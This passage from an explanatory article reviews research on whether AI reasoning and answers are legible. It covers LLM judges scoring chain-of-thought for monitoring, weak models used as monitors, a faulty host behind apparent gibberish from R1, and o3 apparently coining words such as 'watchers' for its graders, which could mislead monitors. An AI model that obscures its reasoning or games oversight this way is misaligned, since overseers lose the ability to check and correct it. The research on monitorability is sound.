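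Emmons and colleagues began with questions hard enough that a model should need to reason in writing. They took these from two sets of expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond), a math competition (AIME) and a set of abstract puzzles (ARC AGI). They kept only the responses with correct answers, because a model may write confusedly just because a question is too hard for it. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then gave each reasoning text two whole-number scores from 0 to 4. The researchers divided the scores by four and averaged them to get percentages.

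The instructions include sample scores for a simple question in English about the length of the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4.

| Reasoning before the answer "5" | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| A full calculation that names the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Complete reasoning, but in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only the step √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A dreamlike story in which clouds and a bird supply the numbers | 2 | 2 |

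The German example gets zero because Emmons and colleagues want a monitor to flag any unexpected switch of language. This scoring is reasonable for detecting a problem but poor for diagnosing it, because fluent German and random letters get the same legibility score and differ only in their coverage score.

To check the judge, Emmons and colleagues first damaged a good solution to a chemistry problem by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores came out as expected. They then damaged real reasoning texts automatically. They encoded some in Base64, which turns text into letters and digits, and had a model rewrite others in a made-up language, with nonsense words, or in the odd style from the anti-scheming study. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 0 and 50. When they removed reasoning steps instead, coverage fell while legibility often stayed high.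 The judge can therefore detect crude damage to legibility and distinguish it from missing steps. These checks didn't test whether its scores match how well people understand naturally occurring text.

On undamaged text, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored above 99 per cent for legibility, and Qwen3 235B scored 97.3. Coverage ranged from 95.3 per cent for Qwen3 to 99.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No text scored below 2 for legibility, and the judge faulted the weakest texts for circular or convoluted writing, not strange vocabulary.

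Those numbers are reassuring about these models on these questions, but they are weak evidence about other models or tasks. They date from October 2025, before Mythos 5 or Astra. They exclude wrong answers, and with them any illegible reasoning that ended in failure. Benchmark questions are also unlike the long training episodes in which Mythos 5's text became hard to follow. Jose, who also used an LLM judge in 2025, reported illegible reasoning from R1, one of the models that scored above 99 here. Emmons and colleagues accept that their method may overestimate how easy models are to monitor in practice.

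A judge may also follow text that people can't. The instructions describe a typical reader without outside help, and the low scores for Base64, which a capable model may be able to decode, suggest that the judge took this into account. Missing steps are harder to catch, because a judge that finds a step obvious may not notice its absence. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability effectively determines which steps a text can skip and still get full marks for coverage.

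Emmons and colleagues also repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. Qwen3's legibility score dropped from 97.3 to 93.6 per cent and R1's from 99.2 to 97.8, while the other three scores barely changed. The drops would make sense if a weaker judge has more trouble reading, but Flash may simply be stricter. They see no substantial difference between the two sets of results.

### Giving the text to a weaker reader

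Another approach is to test whether a reader can use the text. Roytburg and colleagues gave reasoning from 12 open models to two much smaller ones, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and checked whether it helped them reach the right answer. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT, and the comparison used only problems that all 12 models had solved.

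They split each text into sentences and cut it off at a series of points, one every three sentences. At each cut, the small model saw everything up to that point, continued the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens and gave an answer. If $\mu(x)$ is the small models' accuracy after seeing the first $x$ per cent of the text, and $X$ is the set of points from 2 to 100 per cent, the main score is

$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu(x).$$

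The measure gives higher scores to text that helps the small models all the way through. Suppose there were only four points. A text that brought the models to 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent accuracy would score 50. A text that left them at 10 per cent for the first three points and brought them to 90 at the last would score 30, even though their final accuracy was higher.

It would also reward a text that simply gave the answer in its first sentence. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second measure, based on where the small model first gets the answer right. If $h(x)$ is the share of texts for which this happens at point $x$, the measure is

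$$-\frac{\sum_{x\in X} h(x)\log h(x)}{\log |X|}.$$

It equals 1 if first successes are spread evenly over all the points and 0 if they all occur at the same point. A third measure is how often further reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one.

The main results for six of the models on MATH show that short reasoning can be hard to use:

| Model | Own accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Transfer utility |
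|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 593 | 39.1% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model overall and among the least useful to a weak reader, yet Emmons and colleagues' judge gave it 99.7 per cent for legibility. These results can both be right, because each sentence may be readable while the text skips steps that a small model can't supply. Consistent with this, the judge gave GPT-OSS-120B one of the lower coverage scores, 96.7 per cent.

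Roytburg and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off in which the most accurate and most concise models write the least useful reasoning, but their evidence about accuracy is thin. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.35 across 12 models, and two of the most accurate models, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third for transfer. Length correlated more strongly with transfer utility, at 0.68.

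Length doesn't fully explain the scores, though. On MATH, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 32-billion-parameter model both averaged about 1,300 tokens, but QwQ's text scored 52.8 per cent and the distilled model's scored 40.6. When Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length statistically, the new ranking still correlated with the original at 0.73. The ranking also changed little when they used a somewhat stronger reader, OLMo-3-7B.

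Transfer utility can also predict whether a weak model will make a good monitor. Roytburg and colleagues had a larger model insert an error into correct reasoning, then asked small models whether the reasoning was sound. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini's flags were more often correct for text from models with high transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90). But the smaller Llama model's overall detection on the same problems was worse with high-transfer text. On the science questions, no relationship remained after adjusting for length, possibly because a small model can redo algebra but can't check a chemistry fact it never learned.

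A low score may therefore reflect the reader's limits. Luo and colleagues found that strong models could use Astra's compact reasoning with almost no loss, while weaker models sometimes failed to give an answer that the text already contained.

A small language model isn't a good substitute for a person either. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test human readers, who may find 581 tokens with a few gaps much easier to follow than 4,471 tokens with none. An expert can fill the gaps, and anyone can lose track of what a long text is saying. The direct way to find out whether people can follow a text is to ask several people with the relevant expertise to explain what it means, then compare their explanations.

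### Raw reasoning and summaries

These scores mean little when the reasoning a product displays is only a summary. Emmons and colleagues scored the internal reasoning, which limited them to models whose raw text they could obtain. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their interfaces return only summaries. As a result, the systematic scores cover mostly open models. The strangest text comes from closed models, for which outsiders depend on excerpts that developers and their partners choose to publish. Those excerpts can prove that a kind of text exists, but they can't be used to work out how common it is.

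Summaries can also change the tone. Techno 之王 describes a comparison of raw reasoning with its summaries in which a complaint about a tedious task was turned into enthusiasm for a challenge. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5's training also relied on summaries. Two older Claude models summarised the several hundred thousand transcripts and scored each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. This process found the card puzzles, but if a summariser had turned milder shorthand into fluent English, anyone who didn't open the original would have missed it.

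## Testing whether training, not thought, makes the prose hard

The strangest published excerpts come from reasoning text, but people also struggle with final answers. Users of Anthropic's Claude call its dense recent style "Claudish". In University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as technical vocabulary, such as "gated on", "load-bearing" and "byte-identical", used in very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships. Many of the words already existed in technical fields that Deng knew less well, and Deng started using some of them after enough time with coding agents. This is consistent with the text being hard to follow because it uses unfamiliar words for ordinary concepts.

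If training produced the hard-to-follow style, different training should change it without making the model much worse at its tasks. Clark and colleagues counted difficult constructions in the output of 14 models, then trained a small model under a length penalty to see whether its grammar would change.

### Constructions that slow readers down

Clark and colleagues chose features that earlier experiments on people had linked to harder reading. The examples in this table come from the models' replies, and the right-hand column gives a plainer wording.

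| Feature | Example | Without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "verified red" | "confirmed to fail" |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | "A cat is much calmer if it can always get up and away" |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | "the job that you hate" |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | "something that generates soundtracks for horror movies" |
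| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | "put it in your calendar" |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | "We keep coming back to the same point" |

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words. In the sentence about the cat, the reader must hold "cat" in mind for seven words before reaching its verb, "is". Long sentences leave room for longer links, so Clark and colleagues adjusted for sentence length. They measured rare sequences by counting pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a reference collection of human text and, separately, by checking how badly a simple statistical model of three-word sequences predicted the replies.

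None of these examples is hard to understand on its own, but text that uses such constructions constantly might be. The counts also miss some of the worst problems, since a short, grammatical sentence can score well on every measure and mean nothing to a reader who doesn't know what "the lever" refers to.

Clark and colleagues did not test human readers. They inferred difficulty from earlier reading experiments, in which how hard a construction was to read depended on the words in it. Object relatives, for example, are easier to read when they are frequent or when one noun refers to a living thing and the other does not.

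### Comparing models with people and with translations

The nine frontier and near-frontier models were four versions of Claude (Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and two open-weight Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Each model held ten casual conversations and five coding sessions, with another model playing the user, and wrote 70 essays on school assignments. Five small open models from the Llama and Olmo families did some of the same tasks. Clark and colleagues analysed only the replies to the user, so their results don't cover reasoning text.

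All nine recent models used rare word sequences and inanimate subjects with animate verbs more often than human writers did. In conversation, most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that".

The human data in this comparison are weak. For rare sequences and inanimate subjects, Clark and colleagues had no human figures for chat or coding, so the result depends on essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They used only highly graded essays, but a skilled adult might also choose rarer word pairs than a teenager. For conversation, the human text came from film and television subtitles, which are not much like a discussion of whether to rent or buy a home.

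The second comparison avoids that problem by using the models' own sentences. Clark and colleagues used a translation model to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. For example, "calendar it" might come back as "put it in the calendar". If a construction is rarer in the back-translated text, English had another way to express the same content, and the language model used the harder one.

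Nearly all the recent models used rare sequences more often than the round-trip versions of their own text did in every setting. The same mostly held for nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that". Object relatives with "that" were less common than in the round-trip versions, which suggests that the models tend to leave out the optional word. Longer dependencies and stacked nouns were also more common in the models' chat and coding text, but not in their essays.

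The translator's tendency to flatten text can't fully explain these results, because it would have affected all the models' output, and the output of the Llama models and the basic Olmo model changed little. The method also relies on the translator to preserve meaning, and a terse sentence about code could easily lose some when translated through Japanese.

The Olmo results are the most useful for separating the effects of training from those of thought. Olmo 3 7B comes in a base version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a reasoning version. The effects were larger in the instruction-trained version than in the base version, and largest in the reasoning version, where they matched those in the frontier models. If hard prose came from concepts too advanced for English, a model with only 7 billion parameters should show much less of it than frontier models do. However, the reasoning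 version differs from the other two in several ways besides its rewards, and a software quirk meant it also ran with different background instructions.

### What a small model learned under a length penalty

Clark and colleagues tested whether pressure for brevity could produce such habits by using reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The model's task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Given the event "mail", the agent "he", the object "a book" and the recipient "the kids", it could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, but the second is one token longer.

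The reward for a sentence $y$ written in response to a description $x$ was

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,f(y) - \lambda |y|,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the content is correct, $f$ is 1 if the format is correct, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. If the two sentences take 7 and 8 tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.03, they earn 0.79 and 0.76. The model never receives an instruction to be terse, but the shorter sentence always earns slightly more.

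In half of the runs, a second penalty, with strength $\beta$, discouraged the model from drifting away from its original word probabilities. In theory, the best balance between the two penalties multiplies the odds of the short version $s$ against the long version $l$ by a fixed factor:

$$\text{new odds of } s = e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta} \times \text{original odds of } s.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how many more tokens $l$ has than $s$. With $\beta$ at 0.04 and the largest length penalty, 0.1, one extra token in $l$ multiplies the odds of the short version by about 12. A model that had used each version half the time would then use the short one 92 per cent of the time. With the smallest penalty, 0.01, it would do so 56 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ is zero, the shift toward the short version continues until training ends.

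The results followed this pattern. With $\beta$ in place, the preference for short versions rose gradually as the length penalty increased. Without it, even the mildest length penalty made the model drop an optional "that" more than 98 per cent of the time in the constructions it had trained on. People, by contrast, are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

After training on phrases such as "knew (that) the answer was wrong", the model also began dropping "that" from "sure that" and "so that", although this training had not covered them. The effect spread less to unrelated grammar, where only one of four choices shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only when $\beta$ was zero.

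So a length penalty is enough to make a model leave out optional words, but this doesn't show that length penalties made frontier models hard to read. Clark and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it reproduces only a small part of the style, mainly dropped words and shorter word orders. It didn't test whether a length penalty also produces noun strings like "horror movie soundtrack generator" or metaphors like a conversation that eats its own tail.

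Models trained without either penalty ended up using the short version anywhere from never to always, depending on the random seed. Training can therefore also leave a model with a rigid habit by accident, without any pressure for brevity, as the by-product explanation predicts.

Some Claudish isn't much shorter than plain English either. A LessWrong post, *why does claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, sets sentences from Fable 5 beside literal translations and suggests that the style compresses relationships between things. But "The files argue back, the talk doesn't" is only one word shorter than its translation, "Written files can contradict a live ongoing discussion", so pressure to save tokens doesn't explain the metaphor well. The translations are evidence against a representation gap for these sentences, if the translator, who had the original conversations, understood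 them correctly.

### Rewards for clearer writing

An Anthropic engineer responsible for fine-tuning Claude gave a different explanation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026). The engineer said that after Opus 4.6, Anthropic concentrated more on math and code, and also trained its models heavily in writing technical explanations for other AI models. Because AI models have far more working memory than people do, dense text suited them, and Anthropic's models learned to write for AI.

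This is a version of the missing-reader explanation in which the model learned to write for a reader during training, but the wrong kind. The engineer, unlike outsiders, knows what the training contained. The claim about cause is still a judgement, because the report doesn't compare models trained with and without those explanations. If the claim is right, other strong models should follow Claudish easily while people struggle, and naming a human reader should help.

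The engineer proposes rewarding explanations that people find concise and readable, and doing so more as training on math and code increases. DeepSeek used a related reward when training R1, which was the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. DeepSeek accepted the slight drop in performance this caused because people found the result more readable. But under this reward, a page of English fragments would score as high as a clear English proof. R1 had also been mixing human languages, so the drop in performance is weak evidence about concepts that no human language can express.

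Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to rewarding readability itself in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), an experiment on grade-school math with models much weaker than today's. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played a helpful role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted when it played the opposite role. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. Training with the verifier made the helpful prover's solutions easier to check, even for people with little time, but that prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone. English can express every concept in grade-school math, so a loss of accuracy under readability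 training is not good evidence of a gap between internal states and words.

The best recent case of clearer writing is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Clark and colleagues' study compared it with Opus 5 on seven measures in three settings, and it scored lower in 19 of the 21 comparisons. In eight of those, the 95 per cent intervals didn't overlap. The comparisons aren't independent, because several use the same replies, but the direction is consistent.

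Less direct evidence points the same way. The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by people and ten models on 9,974 matched topics. Franzen reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) that the gap between Claude's overall word use and people's fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) finds the gap growing for GPT models. These figures measure word choice, and a text can use words at human rates and still be impossible to follow.

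Oberoi (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*, quotes an early user, an engineer at the Chicago Trading Company, who called the model's writing "easy to follow and more coherent than Opus 5's". Anthropic selected and published the early users' comments, so they are not a fair sample. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Anthropic also says that its smaller model writes more clearly than the previous generation.

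Opus 5.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it performs at about the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. On large coding tasks, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, it matched or beat Opus 5 while using fewer tokens, even though it ran at medium effort and Opus 5 at high. So a model can write clearer final answers while performing better and using fewer tokens overall. But the two models differ in much more than their writing, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a version trained without a reward for clarity would have performed better still.

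Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, takes Opus 5.5 as proof that developers can train frontier models to be intelligible. Given the engineer's account as well, that conclusion is reasonable for final answers. But we can't conclude much about reasoning text, which Clark and colleagues didn't measure. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort setting, so it may be doing more of its dense writing in reasoning that users don't see.

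### Reasoning habits and missing context

Many users suspect that a model's private working style carries over into its answers. A software developer writing on slhck.info (2026) found that Claude's compressed half-sentences became more common after long reasoning or many tool calls, though they also appeared in first replies. One example was "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link".

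A model's reasoning style could leak into its answers in two ways. Training on reasoning could change how the model writes everywhere, or the model could pick up labels and half-finished phrases from its earlier work in the same session. Clark and colleagues' small model shows that a writing habit can spread beyond the constructions that training rewarded, though not very far. Their round-trip effects were also smaller in single-prompt essays than in long conversations and coding sessions. This fits the second route, but the difference may also arise because school essays have simpler subjects than software bugs. Mythos 5 usually returned to normal prose before addressing a person, even after very dense reasoning, which is evidence against a general leak.

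To help tell whether dense prose comes from the accumulated context or the model's weights, someone can copy the established facts into a new conversation, without the reasoning or earlier messages, and ask for the same report. If the new report is much clearer, the accumulated context probably made the first one hard to follow. If it is just as dense, the habit is more likely to be in the weights.

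The same developer describes a more specific failure that occurs when a person reviews version 1 of a report and asks Claude for a corrected version 2. Claude writes version 2 for someone who has read version 1 closely. It opens with a table of changes and marks findings as "Retracted" without explaining what they were. One heading followed the pattern "Thing Y is real, but the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated". The corrected heading was "We found Y and the Lever is Z".

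Here the clear version is shorter, so a need to save tokens can't explain the original. The idea also didn't require a concept that English lacks. The original was hard to follow because it didn't allow for a reader who was new to the report. The developer offers a plausible but untested guess that training on code is responsible, because describing only the changes works well for a code edit.

### A test to run on a hard-to-follow answer

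Instructions sometimes fix the problem without retraining. In *Pairing with AI #2*, a developer tells Opus 5 to write in Simplified Technical English, a controlled form of English devised for aircraft manuals, and reports that the model became intelligible within days. The tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* passes on an instruction from Anthropic for making that model's prose less dense and figurative. But the developer at slhck.info found that asking for plain English didn't always work. None of these reports measured comprehension or accuracy, though a small experiment can measure both.

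1. List the facts and steps that the answer must contain, and write a few questions that test whether a reader has understood them.
2. Ask for four versions of the answer. Two keep the original length limit and two allow double the length. Within each pair, one request names a reader, such as "a project manager who knows the product but hasn't seen version 1 or the code", and the other doesn't.
3. Check each version against the list, since a version can become easier by leaving out the difficult parts.
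4. Give each version to several people who match the named reader. Nobody should read more than one version of the same answer, because the first would help them understand the second.
5. Compare their scores on the questions and the time they took.

The invented scores below, in per cent, show the patterns to look for.

| Version | Length was the obstacle | The missing reader was the obstacle | Neither was |
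|---|---|---|---|
| Original length, no reader named | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Double length, no reader named | 75 | 45 | 45 |
| Original length, reader named | 45 | 75 | 45 |
| Double length, reader named | 80 | 80 | 50 |

The first pattern suggests shorthand, and the second suggests a failure to model the reader. The third could reflect a representation gap, but it could also mean that the readers lack the necessary expertise, the original answer was confused, or the model is bad at explaining. One answer isn't enough to tell these patterns apart reliably, so the test needs perhaps a dozen answers of the same kind.

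Rewriting a finished answer can't test whether writing clearly makes the model less accurate, because the model has already solved the problem. The request for clarity has to come before the model starts work, on tasks with checkable answers. Small samples can miss a real drop in accuracy. If a model solves about 80 per cent of tasks and each condition has 100 separate tasks, the difference between conditions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Narrowing that to 2 points takes roughly 3,000 tasks per condition, although using the same tasks in both usually reduces the number.

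### What clearer writing at no cost would show

If the clearer answers contain everything on the list, readers understand them, and accuracy stays the same, that would be strong evidence against a representation gap, at least for what those readers needed to know. Any successful rewrite would be similar evidence. The result would also give people a practical reason to ask for a rewrite.

It would be much weaker evidence about the model's reasoning, because a final answer usually gives a conclusion after the difficult work is over. A chess program can output "Knight to f3" in clear English without showing how it evaluated the position. A model with a large representation gap in its reasoning could likewise pass the test by reporting the parts that are easy to put into words. The list of required content guards against this only if it includes the reasons for the answer as well as the answer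 itself.

A stricter version is to ask the model to reason in plain language, once under a tight token limit and once under a generous one. As with readability training, if accuracy falls only under the tight limit, that suggests the hard-to-follow text was shorthand. If accuracy doesn't fall under either limit, the model didn't need to write down any concepts that English lacks to do those tasks, though it might still use such concepts in its internal states. Developers could train the model to reason plainly instead of asking it to, but its reasoning may then become less honest as it becomes more readable.

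## Testing whether the strange text does any work

If odd words such as o3's "marinade" and "illusions" are part of a model's reasoning, the model should do worse without them. Researchers can test this on any model whose reasoning text they can edit. In a method called prefilling, they give the model a question and some reasoning, present that reasoning as the model's own, and let it continue.

### Five ways to change the text

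Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pens, and 40 of the pens are broken. A model has to work out how many are usable, and writes this invented text:

> Twelve boxes of 15 is 180 pens.
> Vantage 180, overshadow 40 parted.
> So 140 pens are usable.

The simplest test is to delete the odd line. If the model then gives more wrong answers, the line may have helped it reach the right ones. If accuracy stays the same, the line may have been padding, but in this example that result would mean little because the last line still contains the answer. Deletion is informative only if the remaining text doesn't repeat what the model worked out in the deleted passage.

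Researchers can also score every passage for legibility and keep only the ones that pass. This tests all the odd text at once, which helps if each odd phrase contributes only a little. If accuracy falls, the legible passages alone weren't enough for the model. But the scoring may remove passages that are merely dense, such as a line of chemical notation.

Truncation cuts the text off where it turns strange, here after "180 pens". This stops the model from reading the answer off a later line, but it also removes every legible step after that point, so accuracy may fall only because the model has less reasoning to draw on. To check for this, researchers can cut some fully legible texts at similar points and see whether accuracy falls as much. If the model is allowed to keep reasoning after the cut, it may redo the missing work, and unchanged accuracy then shows only that it could reach the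 answer another way.

Another option is to replace the odd line with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as dots. If accuracy falls after deletion but recovers with dots, the model needed the extra positions rather than the words. If dots don't help, the particular words probably mattered, either for their content or because the model was used to having them there.

Resampling avoids editing altogether. The model goes back to a point in its own text and writes the rest again many times. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use this to measure how much a single step matters. If $V(s)$ is the share of continuations from text $s$ that reach a given answer, and $Q(s,a)$ is the share that do so once step $a$ is added, the step's "advantage" is

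$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made a mistake in the setup. That step had an advantage of zero, meaning it didn't change the chance of reaching the model's final answer. Later, the model wrote that it might have put point A in the wrong place, and that step raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent, an advantage of 0.42.

A logically necessary step can have zero advantage if the model would have written something equivalent anyway. The estimates are also noisy. With 50 continuations sampled from just before a step and 50 from just after it, chance can easily shift the difference by 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring steps and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

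By that standard, only 1.8 per cent of the steps that a small Qwen model wrote on math problems were consequential. So an odd sentence that changes nothing is no different in that respect from most ordinary ones. A fair test has to compare odd passages with legible passages from similar places in the text. Reading the text is not a reliable substitute for this measurement. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone, even the best scored far below the maximum that noise in the data allowed.

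### Jose's study of illegible reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models and tried two of these tests. (Jose comments under 1a3orn's post as Jozdien.) DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and the Qwen team's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. Claude models were more legible. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility fell as questions got harder.

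For the main R1 results, Jose used 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, removed the answer options to make the questions harder, and collected three responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. GPT-4o described a text that scored 5 as "moderately legible", while texts that scored 7 and above included complete gibberish. R1 averaged 4.30, and Jose reported that 29.4 per cent of its texts scored above 7.

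Jose also cut reasoning off at a legibility threshold, so the model could use only the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggested that the illegible parts contributed to performance.

The resampling result was less clear. Jose generated 100 responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. Overall, legibility and correctness had very little correlation. Accuracy rose or fell with legibility on many individual questions, though with 100 questions a few such differences would appear by chance.

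These two results are compatible, because a model partway through an illegible solution may need the rest of it even if a legible solution would have worked just as well from the start. Truncation can therefore show that the model was relying on its illegible text without showing that this text was better than legible text.

### A faulty host

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) suspected a simpler cause, badly configured hosting. R1's weights are public, so any company can host it, and Jose had used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such companies. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's reasoning on hard questions was long but fluent, but on badly configured hosts it sometimes lapsed into "token soup", which looked as if the model were picking tokens at random. One of the paper's examples, from a chemistry question, includes "Mom likes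 y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Token soup could also appear in final answers, which suggests that it came from the host rather than from anything R1 had learned about reasoning.

To check, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using Novita as the host instead of Targon, which had handled all of Jose's requests. R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no text scored above 5. The table shows the percentages nostalgebraist calculated from both sets of data. The Targon percentages differ somewhat from those in Jose's paper, and nostalgebraist couldn't determine why.

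| R1's responses | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Illegibility of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Illegibility of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answer | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answer | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The strongest part of the argument is that Novita's copy of R1 gave more accurate answers than Targon's. Legibility scores alone aren't enough to tell which host was faulty, because Novita's copy might have been damaged and lost an advanced way of reasoning that only looked like gibberish. On questions where Targon's texts averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78 per cent of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of Novita's. Selecting the questions on which Targon's texts were least legible probably exaggerates that gap, but the overall figures don't have this problem.

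Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper no longer had good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had chosen hosts by OpenRouter's labels and said afterwards that it would have been better to test how well each host's copy of the model performed. The judge had also given some high scores to reasoning that was hard to follow but legible.

Researchers who get strange text from an open model should rule out a serving fault before running any other test. This means sending the same questions to at least two hosts, several times each, with the same sampling settings, and comparing both accuracy and legibility. The settings must match because a low temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens less random, can reduce illegible text by itself. If one host produces stranger reasoning and worse answers, researchers should discard its data, because a deletion test on that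 data may only measure how well the model performs despite the fault.

Jose's conclusion about R1 has not held up. nostalgebraist didn't rerun R1-Zero or QwQ. Jose's R1-Zero result has some independent support, because DeepSeek had also reported mixed languages and poor readability in that model. Jose thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, but isn't confident.

The claim that larger models are less legible is now doubtful. Smaller models distilled from R1 averaged about 3.3 in Jose's study, so R1 at 2.30 would be more legible than they are, unless their hosts were faulty too. A faulty host could also explain why text is less legible on harder questions, because models write more on them. If a faulty host had a 5 per cent chance of starting to produce gibberish in every 1,000 tokens, about 10 per cent of 2,000-token texts would go wrong, and about 40 per cent of 10,000-token texts.

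Jose still considers the truncation and resampling results some evidence that models can use illegible reasoning. That is reasonable, but the experiments need to be repeated on hosts that pass an accuracy check. This may be difficult. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models at all, as well as the limits of LLM judges in detecting it. One researcher who tried to extend Jose's work gave QwQ complete reasoning texts and sampled new answers from them. The less legible texts led to correct answers more often, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for length.

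### Leftovers or shifting meanings

A faulty host is unlikely to explain o3's strange text, because OpenAI runs the model itself and helped to document its odd vocabulary. The dispute about o3 is whether the odd words are left over from training or have meanings that the model uses.

There is some direct evidence that training can preserve gibberish. Meta's report on a code-writing model, quoted in the comments under 1a3orn's post, says that gibberish usually declines early in reinforcement learning because it tends to earn less reward. It can increase again later, when some attempts containing gibberish happen to succeed. Leftovers would arise this way, though the report doesn't show whether the gibberish helped those attempts.

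Those who think the strange words are leftovers also point to o3's failure to explain them. When a user asked o3 what a string of its odd words meant, it tried letter counts, synonyms and ciphers. It then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, without identifying this as the behaviour it had been asked to explain. Apollo's Bronson Schoen replies that a model could be unable to explain a text and still be able to use it. OpenAI's models also handle their own reasoning separately from text a user sends them, so o3 might be able to use a word in its reasoning but not make sense of it in a user's message.

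The best evidence for shifting meanings comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study that Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published with OpenAI in March 2026. They examined versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more often to mean something outside the scenario it was in, such as whoever or whatever would grade its work. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, for almost anything connected with safety or testing. Each of these words looks normal in a sentence, so finding them took extensive manual reading.

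The study shows that some words acquired fairly consistent new meanings. It doesn't show that those meanings improved o3's answers, and the test scenarios often involved oversight. Sceptics reply that calling a grader a "watcher" is ordinary jargon, not a new language. Schoen accepts that it isn't a new language, but argues that it is enough to mislead someone monitoring the model.

Schoen also agrees that the long repetitive loops almost certainly do nothing. They were much rarer in o3 before its safety training, so they seem to have a different cause from the shifts in meaning. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from people discussing different words, such as "illusions illusions illusions", which is probably a leftover, and "watchers", which probably isn't.

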